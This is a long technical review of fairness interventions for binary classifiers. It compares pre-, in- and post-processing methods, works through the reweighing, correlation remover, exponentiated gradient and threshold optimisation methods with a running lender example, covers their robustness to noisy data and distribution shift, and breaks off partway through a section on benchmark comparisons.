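# How robust are pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing fairness methods? Evidence across datasets

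## Fairness interventions and what it means for them to be robust

A binary classifier is a model that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applications to approve and to refuse. It learns to do this from past cases with known outcomes. A classifier trained only for accuracy may turn down far more women than men, or make more mistakes about one ethnic group than about another. Fairness interventions are methods for reducing such differences by changing the training data, the training procedure or the outputs of the trained model.

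A fairness intervention is robust if the fairness it achieves persists despite defects in the data and changes in the population. Real records contain typing errors, gaps and false answers, and next year's applicants differ from last year's. This definition is loose and researchers interpret it differently, so much of the work of comparing their studies is finding out which defects or changes each one introduced and what it then measured.

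### Scores, cut-offs and groups

Suppose a lender wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. It knows each applicant's features X (income, existing debts, years in the current job), and for past borrowers it also knows the outcome Y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A training algorithm uses the past loans to fit a model that gives each new applicant a score R, with a higher score meaning that repayment is more likely. The lender approves the loan (Ŷ = 1) if R exceeds a cut-off t and refuses it (Ŷ = 0) otherwise. If the lender raises t, it approves fewer applicants who would default but refuses more who would repay.

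The protected attribute A is the recorded characteristic that defines the groups, which here is sex (A = 0 for women and A = 1 for men). The base model is a model trained for accuracy alone, without any fairness method. Deleting sex from the features does not make the base model fair, because other features can stand in for it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such features redundant encodings. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of zip codes, which often indicate race.

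### Three definitions of fairness

Suppose the lender tests its base model on 1,000 past loans with known outcomes and counts the borrowers the model would have approved. The numbers are invented.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 400 | 600 |
| Repaid | 200 | 400 |
| Repaid, and the model approves | 120 | 320 |
| Defaulted | 200 | 200 |
| Defaulted, and the model approves | 20 | 40 |

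Demographic parity asks for equal rates of positive decisions in each group. The fairness gap is the absolute difference between the two rates, so that 0 is perfectly fair:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)|

The model approves 140 of 400 women, a rate of 0.35, and 360 of 600 men, a rate of 0.60. The gap is 0.25.

Equal opportunity looks only at the people who repaid and asks that they have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. In other words, it wants equal true positive rates:

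|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)|

The rates are 120/200 = 0.60 for women and 320/400 = 0.80 for men, which gives a gap of 0.20.

Equalised odds also requires equal rates among the people who defaulted, so both the true positive rates and the false positive rates must be equal. The false positive rates are 20/200 = 0.10 and 40/200 = 0.20, a gap of 0.10. Researchers combine this gap with the true positive gap in different ways. The software package Fairlearn reports the larger (0.20), Le Quy and colleagues add them up (0.30, on a scale that runs to 2), and others take the average (0.15). Equalised odds figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same formula. Taking absolute values also hides the direction of a gap, so a correction that overshoots and leaves men worse off by 0.05 scores the same as one that leaves women worse off by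 0.05.

Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds because they thought demographic parity flawed in two ways, both of which the lender's table shows. First, a perfect model can fail it. Such a model would approve exactly those who repaid, half of the women and two thirds of the men, so its gap would be 0.17 on demographic parity and 0 on the other two definitions. Second, demographic parity can hold when equalised odds does not. If the lender kept its decisions about men but approved 240 of the 400 women by drawing lots, both approval rates would be 0.60, but 60% of the women who defaulted would get a loan, against 20% of the men who defaulted. Hardt and colleagues note that something like this can happen unintentionally when the training data contain few people from one of the groups.

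One practical advantage of demographic parity is that errors in the recorded outcomes cannot distort its measurement, because its formula does not include the outcome, Y.

### Where an intervention acts

Pre-processing changes the data before the lender trains a model on them. In-processing changes the training procedure so that it optimizes for fairness as well as accuracy. Post-processing leaves the trained model as it is and changes its outputs, for instance by giving women and men different cut-offs. Of the 341 publications in the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 212 used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and only 56 post-processing, with 70 using more than one kind.

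### What can go wrong with the data

A trained model may receive an applicant's record that contains errors, such as an income with a missing digit or a job in the wrong category. Small, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is your Fair Model?*, define robustness for fairness as a model's ability to remain fair when its inputs are perturbed, and test it by adding random noise to benchmark data.

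Errors in the lender's old records change the model itself, because it learns from them, and also change any correction that an intervention derives from the same records. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) tests 13 fairness methods against errors in training data. The effect of errors also depends on which columns contain them. Wrong features obscure the relationship between a borrower's circumstances and repayment. Wrong labels, such as a recorded default that never happened, give the model false examples of who repays. When labels are wrong more often, or in a particular direction, for one group, the data have label bias.

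COMPAS, a widely used dataset about defendants in Florida, is the standard example of biased labels. Its labels should record whether a person committed another offence, but they record whether the police arrested that person again, and policing differs between neighbourhoods. As *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) points out, a classifier with equal true positive rates on such labels is fair with respect to arrests but may be unfair with respect to actual offending. Experimenters who corrupt labels on purpose can avoid this problem by leaving the test labels clean. Whether a study did so is worth checking, because corrupted test labels would distort its fairness measurements.

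The recorded group can be wrong too. Small and colleagues mention that people sometimes give false answers about protected characteristics because they fear discrimination. *FairSplit* (2026) simulates the problem by flipping each person's group label with probability p in one version and deleting the label for a fraction p of the training samples in another. When labels are wrong, an intervention that relies on them adjusts for the wrong people, and anyone who uses them to measure the gap compares two mixed groups.

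Fairness can fail even when the records are accurate, for example because the lender expands into another state or the economy changes. A difference between the population a model was trained on and the one it serves is called a distribution shift. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, built datasets from United States census surveys partly so that researchers could train on one state or year and test on another. A training sample can also misrepresent its own population through under-representation, when one group, or one outcome within that group, appears too rarely. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, go further and vary the process that generates the data. They estimate a graph of causes and effects from a dataset, find links whose direction the data don't settle, such as whether gender influences occupation or the reverse,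 and generate a new dataset for each possibility. A robust fairness practice should give consistent results on all of them.

The measured gap also depends on chance. Researchers split the data at random into training and test sets, and a different split would have given a different gap. Islam and colleagues treat variation across training partitions as a separate property, which they call stability. Training itself often involves further random steps, which *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) examines.

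### How to measure the damage

The obvious yardstick is the absolute gap after the disturbance. It answers the question an applicant would ask: how unequal are the decisions now?

Another measure is the gap on noisy data relative to the gap on clean data. Suppose one method's gap rises from 0.01 on clean data to 0.04 on noisy data, while a second method's gap falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The first gap has quadrupled and the second has halved, so the second method does much better on this relative measure, even though the first still has less than half the second's gap on noisy data. Small and colleagues report a relative measure, the robustness ratio, alongside the absolute gaps.

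Relative measures are unreliable when the clean gap is close to zero, because dividing by a tiny number turns small fluctuations into large ratios. Such fluctuations are common. In the lender's table, the equal opportunity gap of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.04 from sampling alone. With a tenth as many borrowers, the standard error would be about 0.13, and the lender could not rule out a true gap of zero. For this reason, Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that auditors should replace single-number gaps with statistical tests, especially for small groups.

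"Relative" has a second meaning in this literature. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) reports each score as the difference from a base model's score on the same data. This difference measures what an intervention contributes, but not how that contribution changes when the data get worse.

The third measure is accuracy, the share of correct decisions, and the gaps can mislead without it. The lender's base model is right about 780 of the 1,000 borrowers, an accuracy of 0.78. A model that approved everybody would have a gap of 0 on all three definitions but an accuracy of 0.60. Something similar happened with real data when Le Quy and colleagues trained an ordinary logistic regression on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. The model predicted that no client in the test set would default, so its equalised odds gap was exactly 0. Its accuracy was 78%, which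 is simply the share of clients who did not default. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, was 0.5, the same as random guessing.

### The benchmark datasets

Most experiments on fairness interventions use a small set of public datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* counted 118 articles that used Adult, 81 that used COMPAS and 35 that used German Credit. *FairRF* (2026) still tests on all three, and also on Bank Marketing. The figures below come from Le Quy and colleagues, except those for ACS Income, which come from Ding and colleagues.

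| Dataset | Rows | Task: predict whether a person ... | Share for whom the answer is yes | Usual protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US, 1994) | 48,842 | earns over $50,000 a year | 25% | sex, race, age |
| ACS Income (US, 2018) | 1,664,500 | earns over $50,000 a year | 37% | sex, race |
| COMPAS (Florida, 2013–2014) | 7,214 | is arrested again within two years | 45% | race, sex |
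| German Credit (1973–1975) | 1,000 | is a good credit risk | 70% | sex, age |
| Bank Marketing (Portugal, 2008–2013) | 45,211 | takes out a term deposit | 12% | age, marital status |
| Law School (US, 1991) | 20,798 | passes the bar exam | 89% | race, sex |

In COMPAS, a positive prediction is unfavorable to the person, so a higher positive rate means worse treatment, whereas in the loan case it means better treatment.

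Adult is popular partly out of habit. Its income threshold of $50,000 is an odd choice, because in 1994 that was the 76th percentile of individual income in the United States, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Few women in the data have a positive label, so any true positive rate for women is calculated from those few. Ding and colleagues designed ACS Income to replace Adult. It uses American Community Survey data on people over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and earned at least $100, and describes each person by ten features. There is a separate dataset for each of the fifty states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, which gives 255 datasets for the same task.

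German Credit has a worse problem, because its column for sex and marital status uses the same code for single men as for women who are married, divorced or separated, so nobody can recover the applicants' sex from it. Many studies have still used sex as the protected attribute, but a gap between men and women on this dataset deserves little trust.

Datasets with the same name can also contain different data. Le Quy and colleagues drop incomplete records and keep 45,222 rows of Adult and 6,172 of COMPAS. Simson and colleagues list four versions of Bank Marketing, from 4,119 to 45,211 rows, and two of Law School, with 18,692 and 22,407. Small and colleagues use the Californian part of ACS Income and report that it has 378,817 rows. According to *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, California's 2018 income data have 195,665 rows, and 378,817 is the number of rows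 in the data for a different task, predicting employment.

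## How the main methods work and which inputs each depends on

Four methods recur in the experiments on robustness: reweighing and the correlation remover (both pre-processing), exponentiated gradient (in-processing) and threshold optimisation (post-processing). In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) examined GitHub repositories that apply fairness software to real problems. They found shares of 44.8% for in-processing, 37.9% for pre-processing and 17.2% for post-processing, counting a repository once under each kind it used. The order is the same in the research literature.

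### Reweighing

Reweighing leaves every row of the training data as it is and changes how much each row counts. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give a row from group a with label y the weight

w(a, y) = P(A = a) · P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of rows that would have this group and this label if group and label were independent. The denominator is the share that actually have them. Combinations that are rarer than independence would predict get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1.

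In the Adult dataset, the label is whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. Kamiran and Calders count 16,192 women and 32,650 men, and the share with a high income is 19.45 percentage points larger among the men. Roughly a third of the rows are women, and about 11% of the women and 30% of the men have a high income. For a sample of 900 rows with these proportions, the weights are as follows.

| | Actual rows | Rows under independence | Weight |
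|---|---|---|---|
| Women, high income | 33 | 71 | 2.15 |
| Women, low income | 267 | 229 | 0.86 |
| Men, high income | 180 | 142 | 0.79 |
| Men, low income | 420 | 458 | 1.09 |

After weighting, 23.7% of each sex have a high income. A training algorithm that accepts weights then counts a mistake about a high-income woman 2.7 times as heavily as one about a high-income man. For algorithms that can't take weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some rows and drop others until the four counts match the middle column. They also describe a more intrusive method, massaging, which changes labels. Here it would relabel 38 low-income women as high-income and 38 high-income men as low-income, choosing the people closest to the borderline.

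Weighting the training data to balance it does not guarantee balanced predictions, because the weights can only change predictions about people whose features do not fully determine their label. If the features identified high earners perfectly, the model would predict every label correctly whatever the weights, and the gap between groups would remain.

Kamiran and Calders designed their weighting method for situations in which the protected attribute is available during training but may not be used afterwards. The weights are used only to train the model, so predictions for new applicants don't require knowing their sex.

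### The correlation remover

When Kamiran and Calders deleted the sex column from Adult, their classifier's demographic parity gap rose from 16.48 points to 16.65. On Dutch census data, the same deletion roughly halved the gap, from 34.91 points to 17.92. Because deleting the column can leave much of the gap in place, the correlation remover also changes the remaining columns.

Das and colleagues trace the method to the Fairlearn software library and not to any paper, although *Learning fair and interpretable representations via linear orthogonalization* describes a close relative. According to Fairlearn's documentation, it fits a linear regression of each feature z on the centered protected attribute, which means choosing the number w that minimizes

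‖z − (A − Ā)w‖²

where Ā is the average of A. It then replaces the feature with the residual

z* = z − (A − Ā)w

and drops the column for A. A parameter α sets the strength. With α = 1 the model receives z*, with α = 0 it receives the original z, and values in between give a blend of the two.

With only two groups, w is the difference between the group averages. Suppose women make up 40% of the lender's borrowers and earn $30,000 on average, while the men earn $40,000. Then w is $10,000 and Ā is 0.6. The method therefore adds $6,000 to each woman's income and subtracts $4,000 from each man's, which makes both averages $36,000.

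The method only makes the groups' averages equal, so other differences between the groups can remain. If a score is normally distributed with an average of 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 among women and 2 among men, about 16% of the women and 31% of the men exceed a cut-off of 1. That is a demographic parity gap of 0.15, even though the score is uncorrelated with sex. Combinations of features can also reveal the group. If debts rise with income among women and fall with income among men, a decision tree can use that difference even after every column has the same average for both sexes. Fairlearn's *Preprocessing* guide therefore recommends the method mainly for linear models and similar models, such as logistic regression.

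The correlation remover does not use the labels, so it cannot be used to target equal opportunity or equalised odds, which are defined using them. If it reduces the gaps between groups on either measure, that is a side effect.

This adjustment requires the protected attribute for every new case, because the lender has to know whether to add $6,000 to an applicant's income or subtract $4,000. Without the adjustment, a model trained on adjusted incomes would receive unadjusted ones, and the difference in averages would return. Some pre-processing methods therefore need the attribute at test time. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) states that only post-processing needs it among the algorithms evaluated there, which is correct because the pre-processing methods in that comparison were reweighing and relabeling.

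### Exponentiated gradient

Agarwal and colleagues look for the most accurate classifier whose violations of a fairness definition stay below a chosen limit ε. Their algorithm trains a series of ordinary classifiers, changing the weights on the data each time, so it works with any training algorithm that accepts weights.

For demographic parity, each group a has two constraints:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1) ≤ ε

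P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) ≤ ε

The first requires the group's approval rate to be not too far above the overall rate, and the second requires it to be not too far below. With women and men, there are four constraints. Because ε limits each group's distance from the overall rate, the gap between two groups can be as large as 2ε, as Fairlearn's *Reductions* guide notes.

Every constraint k gets a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0, which works as a price per unit of violation. Adding the priced violations to the error rate gives the Lagrangian:

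L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σₖ λₖ (vₖ(Q) − ε)

Here Q is a random mix of classifiers, err(Q) is its error rate, and vₖ(Q) is the left-hand side of constraint k. Agarwal and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two players. The learner chooses Q to make L small, while the other player chooses the multipliers to make L large, subject to a cap B on their sum. As long as Q violates a constraint, the second player can raise L by moving weight to that constraint's multiplier. At equilibrium, when neither player can gain by changing their choice, Q is the most accurate mix that satisfies the constraints, up to a small error that shrinks as B grows.

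The algorithm approaches the equilibrium in rounds. Each constraint has a running total θₖ, which starts at 0.

1. Set the multipliers to λₖ = B · exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)).
2. Train the classifier h that makes L smallest for these multipliers.
3. Add η(vₖ(h) − ε) to each θₖ, where η is a step size.

The exponential in the first step gives the method its name. Suppose the lender uses B = 100, ε = 0.01 and η = 0.02. In the first round all four multipliers equal 20. The penalty for approving too many women cancels the penalty for approving too few, and likewise for men, so the first classifier is the base model. It approves 35% of women, 60% of men and 50% of everyone. Women are 0.15 below the overall rate and men 0.10 above it, so θ rises for the two violated constraints and falls for the other two.

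In the second round, the new multipliers lower the penalty for approving a woman by 0.26 and raise the penalty for approving a man by 0.17. An ordinary mistake has a penalty of 1, so approving someone who will default now has a penalty of 0.74 for a woman and 1.17 for a man. If the classifier could use sex as a feature, its best response would be to lower the cut-off on the probability of repayment from 0.50 to 0.37 for women and raise it to 0.59 for men. If it can't, it has to approximate these cut-offs using features that correlate with sex. For equalised odds, the penalty adjustments depend on the label as well as the group, so women who repaid and women who defaulted get different adjustments.

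The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a preset amount, and returns the average of all the classifiers it has trained. This average decides each new applicant's case by drawing one of the classifiers at random and using its decision. Mixing helps because it can produce results between those of the available classifiers. If one classifier approves women at a rate 0.10 below men and another at a rate 0.05 above, using the first for a third of applicants and the second for two thirds gives equal rates. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026), which extends the method to tasks with more than two classes, notes that mixing also turns a non-convex optimization problem into a convex one. However, the same applicant may get a different answer on a second try, according to Fairlearn's documentation.

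Small and colleagues use exponentiated gradient in their noise experiments and describe it as putting exponential weights on a set of predictors. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm instead puts the exponential weights on the constraints and gives every classifier equal weight in the final average. Small and colleagues cite Agarwal and colleagues as their source, so they probably ran the same algorithm and only described it differently.

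Agarwal and colleagues also prove that, for most families of classifiers, the extra violation for a group on new cases shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training cases from that group. For equalised odds, n counts only the people in the group who have a given label. In Adult, the smallest such set is the high-income women, who number about 1,800. The proof assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, so the guarantee does not apply if the new records are noisier or the population has changed.

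The finished classifier doesn't need the protected attribute unless it was included among the features. Agarwal and colleagues included it in their experiments so that their method would have the same information as post-processing. Classifiers tested this way depend on the recorded group for every decision.

### Threshold optimisation

Hardt and colleagues keep the base model's scores and replace the single cut-off t with a separate rule for each group. They find the rules using the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) for every possible cut-off. A very high cut-off approves nobody and gives the point (0, 0). Lowering it moves the point up and to the right until everybody is approved at (1, 1). Each group has its own curve, and the lender's base model puts women at (0.10, 0.60) on their curve and men at (0.20, 0.80)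 on theirs.

Equal opportunity only requires both groups to have the same true positive rate. The lender could keep the men's cut-off and lower the women's until their true positive rate is also 0.80. Suppose this raises the women's false positive rate to 0.40. The lender then approves 160 of the women who repaid, up from 120, and 80 of those who defaulted, up from 20. Overall accuracy falls from 0.78 to 0.76. The actual algorithm tries every true positive rate the two groups could share and chooses the one with the lowest loss.

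If the curves were continuous, this would take one fixed cut-off per group. Real curves are based on a finite number of people and move in steps, so an exact match usually requires some randomization. In an example from Fairlearn's post-processing guide, a model predicts whether hospital patients will be readmitted. Women with a score above 0.110 always get a positive prediction, and those between 0.096 and 0.110 get one with probability 0.371. For men, the band runs from 0.099 to 0.104 and the probability is 0.002.

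Equalised odds is harder to satisfy because both groups must have the same false positive rate as well as the same true positive rate, which puts them at the same point on the ROC plot. The groups' ROC curves may meet only at their ends. Hardt and colleagues solve this by choosing randomly between cut-offs. Using one cut-off with probability p and another with probability 1 − p gives a point on the straight line between the two cut-offs' points, so a group can reach any point between its curve and the diagonal. The points that both groups can reach are those under both curves.

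Suppose the women's curve passes through (0.20, 0.70), directly below the men's current point, and the lender chooses that point for both sexes. For women, the lender only has to lower the cut-off. For men, it can choose at random between a strict cut-off, at (0.10, 0.65), and a lenient one, at (0.80, 1.00), using the strict one six times out of seven. This averages out to (0.20, 0.70). Men above the strict cut-off always get a loan, men below the lenient one never do, and the 280 men in between, almost half of the men, have a one in seven chance. The equalised odds gap is now 0 and accuracy is 0.74. The true positive rate for men has dropped from 0.80 to 0.70, while their false positive rate is still 0.20.

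Fairlearn reaches points below a curve slightly differently, by ignoring the score with some probability and tossing a biased coin instead. In the hospital example with race as the protected attribute, the rule ignores the score for 44.5% of Asian patients and 7.1% of Caucasian patients, and the coin gives a positive prediction 51.1% of the time. Even an Asian patient with the lowest possible score therefore has a 23% chance of a positive prediction. Fairlearn's guide cautions that such randomness is unacceptable in some applications, and that separate rules for each group might count as disparate treatment under American anti-discrimination law.

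Hardt and colleagues illustrate the cost of each definition with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, divided into four racial groups. In their example, a lender profits from lending to applicants whose chance of not defaulting is above 82%. The lender earns 99.3% of the maximum profit with one cut-off for everyone, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equalised odds reduces profit much more than equal opportunity because the lender must predict as badly for every group as for the group whose scores are least informative.

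To construct the rules, the lender needs only aggregate statistics about the score, group and label of past borrowers. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the best possible prediction from the features and the protected attribute, no other method can produce a more accurate classifier that satisfies equalised odds. However, they assume that the joint distribution of score, group and label is known, and ignore sampling error. In practice, the lender estimates this distribution from past borrowers and hopes that it also describes future applicants.

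### Which errors should hurt which method

The table lists the inputs that each method's fairness step uses. The training columns leave out what the model itself needs, because every model trains on features and labels, and errors in either can make any model worse.

| Method | Features, in training | Labels, in training | Protected attribute, in training | Features, for a new case | Protected attribute, for a new case |
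|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | no | yes | yes | yes | no* |
| Correlation remover | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Exponentiated gradient | yes | yes | yes | yes | no* |
| Threshold optimisation | through the score | yes | yes | through the score | yes |

\* Unless the protected attribute is one of the model's features.

Reweighing calculates its weights only from counts of groups and labels, so errors in the training features don't affect them. The correlation remover's adjustment depends on the average of each feature in each group. Random errors that cancel out barely change those averages, and the method can also correct for some systematic errors. If the lender's records understate every woman's income by $2,000, the measured difference between the sexes grows to $12,000 and the adjustment grows with it. This works only while new records contain the same error. If the lender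 fixes its forms after training the model, the old adjustment will be $2,000 too large. Exponentiated gradient and threshold optimisation depend on how many people in each group fall on each side of a cut-off, and random errors can change those numbers even when they cancel out on average.

Label errors should not affect the correlation remover's adjustments, but they change the weights in reweighing. If a third of the high-income women in the Adult sample were wrongly recorded as low-income, the weight of each of the remaining 22 would rise from 2.15 to 3.06. The effect on the other two methods depends on the fairness definition. Under demographic parity, they use labels only to keep the classifier accurate, so wrong labels should reduce accuracy before they reduce fairness. Under equalised odds, they also use labels to determine whose approval rates to equalise.

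Suppose that 50 of the 200 women in the lender's table who repaid are wrongly recorded as defaulters, for reasons unrelated to their scores. The base model still approves 60% of the women recorded as having repaid, so the measured true positive rate is correct. But there are now 250 recorded defaulters, of whom the model approves 50, so the false positive rate for women appears to be 0.20 when it is really 0.10. The rate for men is also 0.20, so a method aiming at equalised odds would detect no difference in false positive rates to correct. A method aiming at equal opportunity would still use the correct true positive rates, although the rate for women would also be wrong if the errors were concentrated among those with low scores.

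Errors in the recorded group can affect all four methods during training, but the correlation remover and threshold optimisation also use the recorded group for each new case, so errors can affect them again. In the lender example, the true difference in income between the sexes is $10,000. If one training record in ten gives the wrong sex, the difference between recorded women and recorded men is only about $7,900, so the correlation remover leaves a true difference of $2,100 even if it gets the right sex for every new applicant. If one new record in ten is also wrong, some women get the men's adjustment and some men the women's, and the remaining difference is $3,700. Threshold optimisation applies the men's cut-offs to a woman recorded as a man. If the lender may not ask about sex, neither the correlation remover nor threshold optimisation can run as designed, but reweighing and exponentiated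 gradient can.

A change in the population can undermine every method, since the weights, adjustments, costs and cut-offs all come from past data. Cut-offs are the easiest to update because the lender needs only the scores, groups and outcomes of some recent borrowers. The other three methods require training the model again.

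## Comparisons on unaltered benchmark data

On benchmark data without added errors, no pre-processing or in-processing method beat threshold optimisation, a post-processing method, in the largest experiment so far. For *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models and applied group-specific thresholds to the most accurate one. Other studies rank post-processing lower, but some of them use a weaker version of it or evaluate it on scores instead of decisions.

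### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Many papers claim to improve on threshold optimisation. Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors have distorted these comparisons.

One error is to compare methods at different levels of fairness. Researchers usually set post-processing thresholds so that the equalised odds gap is exactly 0, because popular software offers no other option, while pre-processing and in-processing methods usually leave some gap. In the lender's example, exact equalised odds lowered accuracy from 0.78 to 0.74. An in-processing method that reached 0.745 with a gap of 0.05 would look more accurate, but the lender could reach 0.75 with the same gap by using the base model for a random quarter of applicants and the equalised odds thresholds for the rest.

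Cruz and Hardt find the best thresholds for any permitted gap r with a linear program, which standard software solves in seconds. The program chooses a point on the ROC plot for each group, within the area that the group's scores can reach. It minimizes expected loss while ensuring that no two groups differ by more than r in their true positive rates or in their false positive rates. Allowing a small gap can also remove the need for random decisions. In one of their examples, exact equality required random decisions but r = 0.05 did not.

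The other error is to compare methods that start from different base models. If a researcher applies an in-processing method to a strong learning algorithm and adjusts the thresholds of a weak one, the in-processing method may perform better only because its underlying algorithm predicts better.

Cruz and Hardt's remedy is unprocessing. They take a model trained with a fairness method, discard its cut-off, and give each group the cut-off that makes decisions most accurate, with no limit on the gap between groups. The resulting accuracy measures how good the model's scores are. If unprocessing raised the accuracy of the lender's in-processing model from 0.745 to 0.77, its scores would be worse than those of the base model, which reaches 0.78. If it raised the accuracy to 0.80, the scores would be better, and the lender should apply thresholds to them instead of to the base model's scores.

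Unprocessing hardly changes a model trained for accuracy alone. Such models tend to be calibrated within each group, so about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay in each group. The most accurate cut-off is then the same for every group.

### The experiment with 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey: income, employment, public health insurance, commuting time and change of address. The datasets have 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each. Race was the protected attribute, and each task was run once with four groups and once with only the two largest, White and Black, which made ten scenarios. The eleventh used a medical survey with 49,075 rows. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because of its measurement problems and German Credit because of its size, age and coding errors.

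Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models in each scenario. The learning algorithms were logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. They used each algorithm alone and with the fairness methods that work with it. The pre-processing methods were the correlation remover and learned fair representations, which re-encodes people's features to hide their group. The in-processing methods were exponentiated gradient; grid search, a simpler related method; and FairGBM, a version of gradient boosting with fairness constraints. They trained each of the 20 resulting combinations 50 times with randomly chosen settings.

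1. Train the 1,000 models on 60% of the data.
2. Unprocess every model on a validation set containing another 20%.
3. Select the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, ignoring fairness.
4. Use the validation set to find the best thresholds for this one model at each permitted gap, in steps of 0.01.
5. On the remaining 20%, compare the results with all 1,000 models in their original form.

In every scenario, the thresholded model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. Exponentiated gradient and FairGBM were the best of the other methods. The pre-processing methods did poorly, and learned fair representations achieved small gaps only with a large loss of accuracy. Exponentiated gradient and grid search took ten to a hundred times as long to train as the base model, while thresholding added little time.

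The result is strong evidence for setting thresholds as the last step, but the other methods may still be useful. On three of the five tasks with four racial groups, the model that Cruz and Hardt selected in step 3 had been trained with a fairness method: the correlation remover for commuting time and employment, and grid search for change of address. They reason that a model trained with a fairness method can come first only if its scores are more accurate, perhaps because the method uses more computing power. Chance may also contribute, because only 50 of the 300 gradient boosting models per scenario had no fairness method, so one of the other 250 could easily come first by a small margin.

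Some scenarios also left almost nothing to compare. With two racial groups, the most accurate models for employment and change of address had gaps below 0.01 before any correction. Income was a harder test, with a gap of 0.38 for four groups and 0.16 for two. All the comparisons concern equalised odds.

### Why thresholds on a good score are hard to beat

Cruz and Hardt explain their result with a theorem by Hardt and colleagues. Let R* be the best possible score, which is the true probability of repayment given an applicant's features and group. Let Y* be the classifier with the lowest expected loss among all those that satisfy equalised odds. If the lender has only an approximate score R, the best thresholds on R give a classifier Ŷ for which

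E[ℓ(Ŷ, Y)] ≤ E[ℓ(Y*, Y)] + 2√2 · d(R, R*)

Here ℓ is the loss from a decision, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The distance d compares R with R* among people in the same group who have the same outcome. It is the largest difference, over all groups, outcomes and cut-offs, between the share of these people whose R exceeds the cut-off and the share whose R* exceeds it. If d is 0.01, thresholds on R lose at most 2.8 percentage points of accuracy compared with the best fair classifier of any kind.

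The proof uses the ROC plot. At any cut-off, R's true and false positive rates each differ from R*'s by at most d, so the two scores' ROC curves lie close together for each group. Both groups can therefore use R to reach a common point within 2d of the ideal fair point, and moving a distance of 1 on the plot changes the expected loss by at most √2.

Gradient boosting on a million census records probably comes close to R*, which would explain why Cruz and Hardt found no exceptions. They expect larger distances from R* on small datasets. On the medical survey, their smallest dataset, thresholds still matched or beat the other methods, but the confidence intervals were wide.

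In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed cases in which post-processing with thresholds fails badly. Suppose half of all borrowers repay, and the lender knows only each borrower's group, A, and one yes-or-no feature, X. A matches the outcome for 95% of borrowers and X matches it for 90%, and the two are independent given the outcome. A classifier that minimizes mistakes will follow A and ignore X, because A is right more often when the two disagree. It approves everyone in one group and no one in the other. Its predictions then reveal only the borrower's group, so post-processing can satisfy equalised odds only by treating everyone alike, with an accuracy of 50%. A classifier that followed X would satisfy equalised odds with an accuracy of 90%.

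The failure comes from discarding the probabilities. If the lender had kept them, there would be four different scores:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.006 | 0.32 |
| A = 1 | 0.68 | 0.994 |

Cut-offs of 0.1 for group A = 0 and 0.8 for group A = 1 give the best fair classifier, which approves exactly the people with X = 1.

Keeping probabilities does not help if the model is too simple to use both features. In another of Woodworth and colleagues' examples, a linear model is limited to one feature. Training selects A, and correcting the model for fairness again leads to a constant prediction, with an average squared error of 0.25. The best fair model of the same type uses X and has an error of at most 0.09.

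These examples need a protected attribute that predicts the outcome better than any other input to the model. Adult differs because most people of both sexes have a low income, so a model given only sex would predict a low income for everyone. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, conclude from Cruz and Hardt's results that ordinary training produces scores good enough for post-processing. They also cite a proof that post-processing can match in-processing without a perfect score if the score is multicalibrated, meaning that its probabilities are right on average within many overlapping subgroups. But they show that errors in the score reduce accuracy more when the permitted gap is small.

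### Scores, decisions and biased labels

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, compared ten methods: four pre-processing, five in-processing and one post-processing, Cruz and Hardt's threshold program. They used neural networks throughout, on the five census tasks and a small school dataset. To measure fairness, they divided each group's rate by the overall rate and took the largest deviation from 1. The lender approves 35% of women, 60% of men and 50% of all borrowers, so its demographic parity violation would be 0.30 on this measure, whereas its fairness gap is 0.25.

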